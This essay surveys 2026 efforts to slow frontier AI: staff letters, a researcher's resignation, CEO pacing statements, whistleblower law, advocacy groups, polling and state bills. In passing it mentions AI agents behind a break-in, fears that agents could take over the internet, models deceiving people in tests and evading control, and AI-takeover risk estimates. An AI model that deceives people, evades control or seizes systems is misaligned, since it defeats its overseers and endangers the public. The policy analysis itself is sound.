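These shares are far smaller than the roughly 90% of OpenAI's staff who backed Altman in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2026 letter's organisers seem to have focused on senior people and the count covers only the first day. But only the 2023 letter included a threat to leave.

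Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, both endorsed the letter. That was fairly easy for them. In Hirschman's account, staff use voice against their managers, but here staff and managers together asked a government to act. Each company says that competition stops it from slowing down alone, and the letter was a request for help with that problem. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

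Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger. It opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether their bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapse, yet begin a joint statement by praising the better commute. In the analogy, anyone would close the bridge at either level of risk.

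Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is weak but thinks it was needed to get so many signatures. People who wanted very different things could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while another signer at the company was against stopping. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of wide support for having a way to slow or stop AI development, but much weaker evidence of how many signers would use it.

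### Coxon's resignation and the statements of 12 September

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

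Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are strong enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

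He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would permanently host outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they could verify.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. The table separates what each man committed his company to from what he only supported or asked of others.

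| Leader | Commitment by his own company | Requests and endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | A law making rivals admit evaluators; joint limits on the pace of progress; agreements between governments |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The same kind of evaluators; no share listing in 2026 | Federal safety standards; agreement that the frontier needs pacing |
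| Elon Musk, SpaceX | None | "Dario is right" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | None | The essay's direction is correct, but the details need work |

No one in the table committed his company to a slower pace that day. Letting evaluators in helps outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, but it doesn't by itself slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training, and that American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over China. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

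Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for new laws before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the statements were an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt. Anthropic's delay to a training run in November partly met that challenge.

### What caused the September statements

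Four rival leaders spoke within days of Coxon's resignation. It may have prompted them to do so, but there were at least five other possible causes.

1. The Hugging Face break-in is one of the two reasons that Amodei gives. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.
2. AI research had sped up. This is Amodei's other reason. He writes that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.
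3. The staff letter had given the idea a name and a large group of supporters. Amodei had signed it, and he borrowed its title.
4. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and politicians had begun to see votes in restraining an unpopular industry.
5. Companies may have wanted to head off a harsher law. Senator Bernie Sanders was already campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Two days after the statements, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. It would also override state AI laws, which many companies would welcome.

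Coxon can't have caused the staff letter, OpenAI's August pause or Anthropic's first pause, because they all happened before 8 September. Altman announced the delay to OpenAI's share listing in an interview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay didn't cause the delay. Nolan had reported two days earlier that the listing was already slipping towards 2027.

But the timing doesn't show which of the remaining causes mattered, because all of them were present in the same week. Amodei might have written 3,800 words in four days because a former employee had embarrassed him, or he might have been working on the essay since July. His own explanation is useful but not decisive, since few executives would admit to acting out of embarrassment or fear of an election. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much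 more than he disagreed, which suggests that he was thinking about the resignation but not that it changed his views.

The events of the summer most likely persuaded Amodei and Altman that AI needed pacing, and the uproar over Coxon probably influenced when they said so and how many people listened. Musk's motives are harder to explain. He had stayed out of earlier calls for any kind of slowdown, but he endorsed Amodei's call about an hour after it appeared. He could have been reacting to the essay, the politics or both.

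If Coxon only brought the statements forward from October to September, then whatever the companies did next happened about a month earlier because of him. He may have had a larger effect on politicians. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

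### Whether a warning needs evidence

Some journalists thought Coxon had wasted his opportunity. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon published no emails or examples, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that general alarm would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

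The criticism is accurate, but it partly misses his point. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that fear of OpenAI and China, which he thought was sometimes excessive, made it easy to justify continuing. There may have been no misconduct to reveal. The race could be too dangerous even if every company in it follows its own rules, and internal emails wouldn't prove that.

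Still, a complaint about a contract is much easier to act on than one about a whole industry. Kokotajlo's refusal led to a specific change within weeks, but nobody could check whether a company had stopped "gambling with our lives".

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supplied some of the support that Coxon's posts lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed his account, as did Marks and another safety researcher, Joe Benton. A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or poorly informed, but that is harder when its head of alignment agrees with him. Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' public support worked together, since he drew the attention but gave up his influence at Anthropic, while they kept theirs.

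Someone planning to resign can't count on the response Coxon got. By paddo's count, Coxon's post had drawn 169 million views by 13 September. Leike's post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Yet Coxon was less senior than Leike and far less famous than Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk.

Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed more than the message. Polls in early 2026 showed opinion turning against data centres, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and chance can determine which post starts it. The number of views therefore doesn't indicate whether Coxon was right or how widely the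 next warning will spread.

### What the law protects

Someone who wants to warn the authorities and keep their job needs legal protection from retaliation. The main American law written for AI employees is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the two levels of protection it creates.

Any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of the law, including SB 53. A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, hides a serious incident or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report dangers that break no law. It's unclear whether this group includes everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

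The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Amodei describes the economic damage from the Hugging Face break-in as minimal, so an OpenAI engineer's advance warning about that break-in alone would probably not have qualified. A warning that a more capable group of agents might take over the internet could have.

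According to the text FindLaw publishes, the law also protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Companies may not use contracts to block the protected reports, but this ban doesn't cover promises not to criticise the company in public. If Coxon had kept his job and published the same posts, SB 53 would not have protected him.

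Employees who do qualify get fairly strong help in court. Once they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. They can claim damages and legal fees. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a business with billions in revenue. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

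When Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals in August 2026, there was no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts, so an employee in those states who thinks a legal AI project could kill thousands of people has no clear protection for telling the government.

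## Public advocacy and protest

People who have never worked for an AI company don't need a whistleblower law to warn the public. But they can't fix a model or argue with its developers' managers, so their theory of change depends on persuading other people:

1. A campaign gets attention.
2. Some of the people who hear the warning become concerned.
3. Some of those make AI a priority when they vote, donate or choose what to buy.
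4. Officials or companies respond to the pressure.
5. Their response makes a catastrophe less likely.

Pollsters have measured the first three links, and the third is weak. Bills, lawsuits and company announcements show that the fourth sometimes happens, but it is hard to tell which campaign, if any, caused them. Nobody has measured the fifth. Some groups bypass the third link by appealing directly to legislators or judges.

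### The groups and their demands

Six of the best-known groups all think advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they ask for different things.

| Group | Main methods | Central demand |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, lobbying, grants | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, training, expert statements | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
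| PauseAI | Lawful protests, volunteers who contact politicians | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful systems |
| Stop AI | Civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| ControlAI | Briefings for legislators, online tools for writing to them | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Books, interviews, draft treaties | An international halt |

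ControlAI has some of the clearest results. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, though signing a statement of support does not commit them to voting for a law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course the most. It had worked for about two decades on the theory of how to make a superintelligence safe, and its leaders had regarded public persuasion as a distraction. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public argument ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. The response to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had also convinced them that the public and politicians were more willing to listen than they had assumed.

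The institute's leaders think an international halt is unlikely, but more likely than a technical solution within a few years. Someone more optimistic about alignment would see the change as a waste of rare expertise.

### Three statements and a book

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, but no company paused. Elon Musk signed it the same month he set up xAI. The Center for AI Safety's statement that May had more obvious support from people in power. The British government announced the first international AI safety summit eight days after that statement, although officials had probably already begun planning it.

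In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute sought a wide range of signers for a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, but the heads of the frontier AI companies did not.

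A month earlier, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose or inspect the resulting goals. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would take the resources people need to live. They propose a treaty under which nobody could run more than a handful of advanced chips without international monitoring.

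Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the two men met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in February 2026. Seven months later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. This is about as clear a link between a campaign and a bill as anyone can find, but Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation came between the meeting and the bill. The two men may have had more influence on what he asked for than on his decision to act.

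### Agreement and priority

Most Americans agree with much of what the campaigners say. In late September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. More than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence, according to a survey that Mousicos describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

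But support for a halt depends on what other options a poll offers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared nearly two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill. Quinnipiac instead gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% thought they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Many people who say yes to a pause would probably choose something milder if the poll offered it.

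People also care more about other issues. In the spring, 93% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 6% named AI or data centres. The survey predates the summer's incidents and measures what staff believed about voters, but a campaign also has to change those beliefs. In November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

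Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own.

Attention doesn't reliably produce concern either. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, which had an enormous audience, both happened between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, and was 53% in September. A question about daily life may not measure new fears of extinction. Still, a campaigner who counts views or signatures could easily overestimate how many people have changed their minds.

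How much priority voters give to AI can matter more than how many of them are concerned about it. Suppose 70% of voters in a district want AI to slow down, but only 2% would switch candidates over it. If they all switch the same way, the margin moves by four points. That is enough to decide a close race, but a politician with a safe seat can ignore all 70%. Campaigners might therefore gain more by persuading a few thousand mildly concerned people in a close district to vote on the issue than by persuading millions more people to express support in polls.

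### A bill and a lawsuit

Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved.

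*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This is much broader than the usual meaning and could arguably include models already on sale. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have deceived people in tests. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but a regulator who took these definitions literally could prohibit many ordinary products.

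A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill anyway, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Democrats won control in November, but Trump could veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

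Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, it joined three other nonprofits in asking a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing any new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The other nonprofits were the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.

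The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke a California law against unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. A private group can sue under this law only if it has itself lost money or property, so the plaintiffs say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies' leaders.

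Halting a whole industry, largely because of harm that hasn't happened yet, would be an extraordinary step for a judge. Even without winning, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents if the case survives the early motions, and these might provide the kind of evidence that journalists wanted from Coxon. However, if lawyers use executives' warnings against them, executives have a reason to stop giving warnings.

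### What experiments show about radical groups

Campaigners disagree about whether a movement's radicals, whom sociologists call its radical flank, help or hurt its moderates. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 1,116 and 1,656 American participants. Each person read about two groups in the same movement and rated both. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

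In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocating violence. In the second, on climate change, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows how people rated the moderate group. It gives the gain from radical tactics in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from person to person.

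| Rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group radical | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Animal rights, support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate, identification (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
| Climate, support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Climate, willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

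These gains are real but small. With a gain of 0.14, there is about a 54% chance that a random person who read about radicals would support the moderate group more than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% by pure chance. In the first experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained. Attitudes to the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat, didn't change.

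A radical agenda didn't raise support for the moderates in either experiment. Only the radicals' tactics made a consistent difference. The experiments therefore give little support to some people's hope that demanding a permanent ban makes a demand for safety testing look modest.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast vivid. If weeks had passed, they might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones. The researchers also compared the effect of a radical second group with that of a peaceful one, but never tested having no second group, so the results don't show that a movement gains by adding radicals.

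A real protest provides similar evidence. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. But the researchers couldn't choose at random who heard about the protest, so other differences between people might explain part of the effect.

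Other research suggests that extreme protest can reduce support for a cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which it made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to Trump. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the US from 1960 to 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 2 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably tipped the 1968 election. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities, also concludes that peaceful protests tend to raise public support and that violent ones may lower it.

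### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed other AI executives' names and home addresses. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment.

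The flank experiments are not good evidence that the attack helped moderate groups. A firebomb at a family's home is far worse than anything the participants read about. They also read about two clearly separate organisations, whereas the suspect had posted in a peaceful group's forum. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. They also think moderates can strengthen the contrast by publicly distancing themselves, so PauseAI's statement was both right and tactically sensible.

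Transformer found that many people on social media cheered the attack, while AI safety insiders condemned it. These comments come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show what the public thought. Later polls can't isolate the effect of the attack either, because so much else happened that summer.

Killing an executive would be wrong whatever its effects, and it would also be unlikely to reduce the risk from AI. OpenAI has thousands of employees, other leaders who could take over and several close rivals, so the race would continue. The killing would also give governments and companies a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a security threat.

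### Can warnings backfire?

Critics of public advocacy argue that warnings about powerful AI encourage people to build it. Transformer notes, for example, that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Dickens agrees that much past advocacy backfired. He thinks campaigners were wrong to stress that AI was important and should instead stress that it is dangerous.

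It is hard to warn that AI is dangerous without also suggesting that it is useful, because anything powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to win a war. But this objection to public warnings was much stronger in 2014, when few investors or politicians had thought about superintelligence. By late 2026, Anthropic had completed its record share sale and the US president was describing superintelligence as a race to win. Investors and governments are unlikely to learn anything new about how powerful AI might become from one more warning.

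Another fear is that AI safety will become a partisan cause, so that one party blocks whatever the other proposes. There are some signs of this. Both of the bill's sponsors are on the left, and Trump has attacked what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In Labow's figures, more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) think AI is developing too fast. However, these are majorities of both parties, and similar shares of each want the government to make human control of AI a priority. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

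The issue isn't firmly partisan yet, and campaigners can still affect whether it becomes so. A group that puts all its effort into the Sanders bill may win over committed progressives but lose Republican votes it will need later. The October 2025 statement, which Bannon and Rice both signed, seems a better model for keeping the issue from becoming partisan.

Campaigners can also act too early. If they predict disaster by a certain date and it doesn't come, people may ignore them when the danger is real. A premature pause could waste political support. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. If he was right, six months of work on them during a pause would have achieved little.

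Dickens replies that nobody can pass a policy without advocating for it, so campaigners must at some point accept some risk of backfiring. Waiting would make sense if advocacy were likely to work better later, but he rarely hears critics argue that, and they usually oppose advocacy whatever the timing. Ideally, experts would spend 10 or 20 years working out the right policies before anyone campaigned for them, but he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive first. He also reviewed historical examples, and his impression is that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than it uses up political support for it, though he found cases of both.

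I find his reply a convincing argument for building organisations early, since a group founded after a crisis begins will probably miss its chance to influence the response. It is a less convincing argument for asking for a pause at any particular moment. Campaigners can prepare for a halt, and explain what evidence would justify one, without claiming that catastrophe is a year away.

### Recruiting beyond the technical core

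In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimates the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The protesters wanted chief executives, among other things, to promise to pause if everyone else did too. This demand is sensible because it addresses the companies' complaint that they can't stop alone, but it is hard to rally a large crowd around a conditional demand.

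Transformer argues that the movement needs people who care about jobs, surveillance, children or a data centre near their home. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says these people will fight hardest because AI already affects them. He thinks Congress will eventually act on AI, and that whoever has organised by then will shape the law. The opposition is organised, and one pro-AI political fundraising network, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million.

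Opposition to data centres is the most obvious basis for an alliance. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters in November opposed building them in their communities. Very few people who worry about extinction could attract that much local support by campaigning on extinction alone.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every concern about AI will end up dropping extinction. The measures a crowd may rally for, such as a ban on data centres or a child safety law, aren't necessarily good AI policy. He thinks the safety community's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. The Center for AI Safety met this problem on a small scale when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead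 its public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

Leicht is right that some popular demands would do little to prevent extinction. A law on chatbots for teenagers wouldn't stop a company from training a superintelligence. If one county blocks a data centre, the company can build it in another, although enough refusals could slow the growth of computing power everywhere. A coalition therefore helps most when its members want the same measure for different reasons. For example, parents might want independent safety tests to protect their children, while researchers might want them to catch models that evade control.

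The November lawsuit is an early test of Leicht's fear that allies will water down the demand. A children's safety group and a consumer group joined it, and the plaintiffs still asked for a halt to new frontier models and warned of a permanent loss of control. However, a complaint can include every ally's concerns, so the plaintiffs did not have to choose among them. The harder test will come if the companies offer to settle, or if Congress offers a law that protects children and workers but does not restrict the race to superintelligence.

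## Policy organisations and lawmaking

Members of Congress have small staffs and many subjects to cover, so they often start a bill from text that an outside group has prepared. People who do policy work because of existential risk want the text for AI bills to be good. They also want officials who understand it to be in place before a crisis creates pressure to act quickly.

### How a policy nonprofit works

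Suppose a group wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents to the government. Its researchers work out what should count as an incident and who should receive the report. Lawyers turn the answers into a bill, with thresholds meant to cover the largest developers but not students who rent a chip. Staff then brief legislators' aides and look for a legislator willing to introduce the bill. They also recruit allies that other legislators already trust, such as a union or a parents' organisation.

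Once the bill starts to advance, companies ask for amendments, and the group has to decide quickly which ones to accept. If the bill passes, an agency must hire people to read the reports and punish companies that don't send them. Somebody has to check that the agency does this, often after journalists and donors have turned to other issues.

US law limits how much charities can lobby, so many groups keep a separate arm for it. Another way to influence lawmaking is through fellowships such as those run by TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pay people who understand technology to work in government, usually for about a year and at little or no cost to the office they join. Horizon started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

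A fellow can make a large difference, because without them the office may have nobody who understands AI except visiting lobbyists. But fellows work for the legislator, and one who pushed a donor's agenda would soon lose the legislator's trust. In 2023 Politico reported complaints that donors worried about extinction were paying for staff in the offices that would write AI rules. Even a fellow who gives honest advice can be suspected of serving the donors.

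### Research or advocacy

People in AI governance disagree about whether the field needs more ideas or more people to argue for them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, who admits to having a stake in the answer. It cites an estimate that US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

That ratio comes from a count of staff at American organisations, which found about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. The man who made the count ran an advocacy group that was running out of money. Job titles are also only a rough guide, since researchers brief officials too. But he calculated that the ratio would still be nearly three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional advocate.

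If research helps only by making advocates more effective, the ratio of advocates to researchers matters a lot. With 56 advocates, adding one increases the total by about 1.8%, so another researcher would have to make all 56 about 1.8% more effective to do as much good. With 500 advocates, a 0.2% improvement would be enough.

The essay also estimates how few officials have heard the argument:

- Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.
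- Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". A word count like this misses people who describe the same danger in other terms.
- Forty members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three were pushing for safety even at some cost to themselves.

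One meeting with an official is unlikely to change much. The essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion measured, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials therefore need to hear the same warning several times from different people, and donors are mistaken to regard a second group giving that warning as a duplicate of the first.

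The argument for research is that officials who are convinced of the risk will ask what to do. The ability to halt dangerous AI doesn't exist yet, and Barnett and Scher want governance research to secure it. The essay relies on Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A, though he has since reduced the estimated benefit. But Plan A depends on verification equipment, and designing it takes research rather than advocacy.

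The ratio is a poor guide on its own. Requirements for incident reports and independent audits already exist as legal text and mainly need advocates. A verifiable treaty needs both engineers and advocates, and the engineering may take longer than the advocacy.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047 got through almost every stage of the process before it failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and people worried about extinction were involved from the start through its sponsors. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic power.

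The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack;
- keep back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
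- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that regulating frontier AI was a job for Congress. Anthropic offered its support in return for changes. Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he did not endorse it. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

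Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it applied only to the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Nobody outside his office knows how much the industry's opposition influenced him. He didn't ask for a broader bill, though, and the one he signed a year later also applied only to the largest developers.

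### What became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as a way to act before the evidence is complete. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, while the government gets the means to check their claims. The evidence this produces can then support stricter rules.

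SB 53 put the idea into law. Encode and an economic security group sponsored it too, this time with the Secure AI Project, another safety nonprofit, and Anthropic endorsed it. A summer 2025 draft would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill that September.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened even more. In June 2025, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes got a version through the legislature that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's.

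In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers.

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Independent audits | Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown ability, incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | Yes |
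| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | No |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds the same pattern more widely. The strictest bills failed, and the ones that became law mostly matched what the industry already did.

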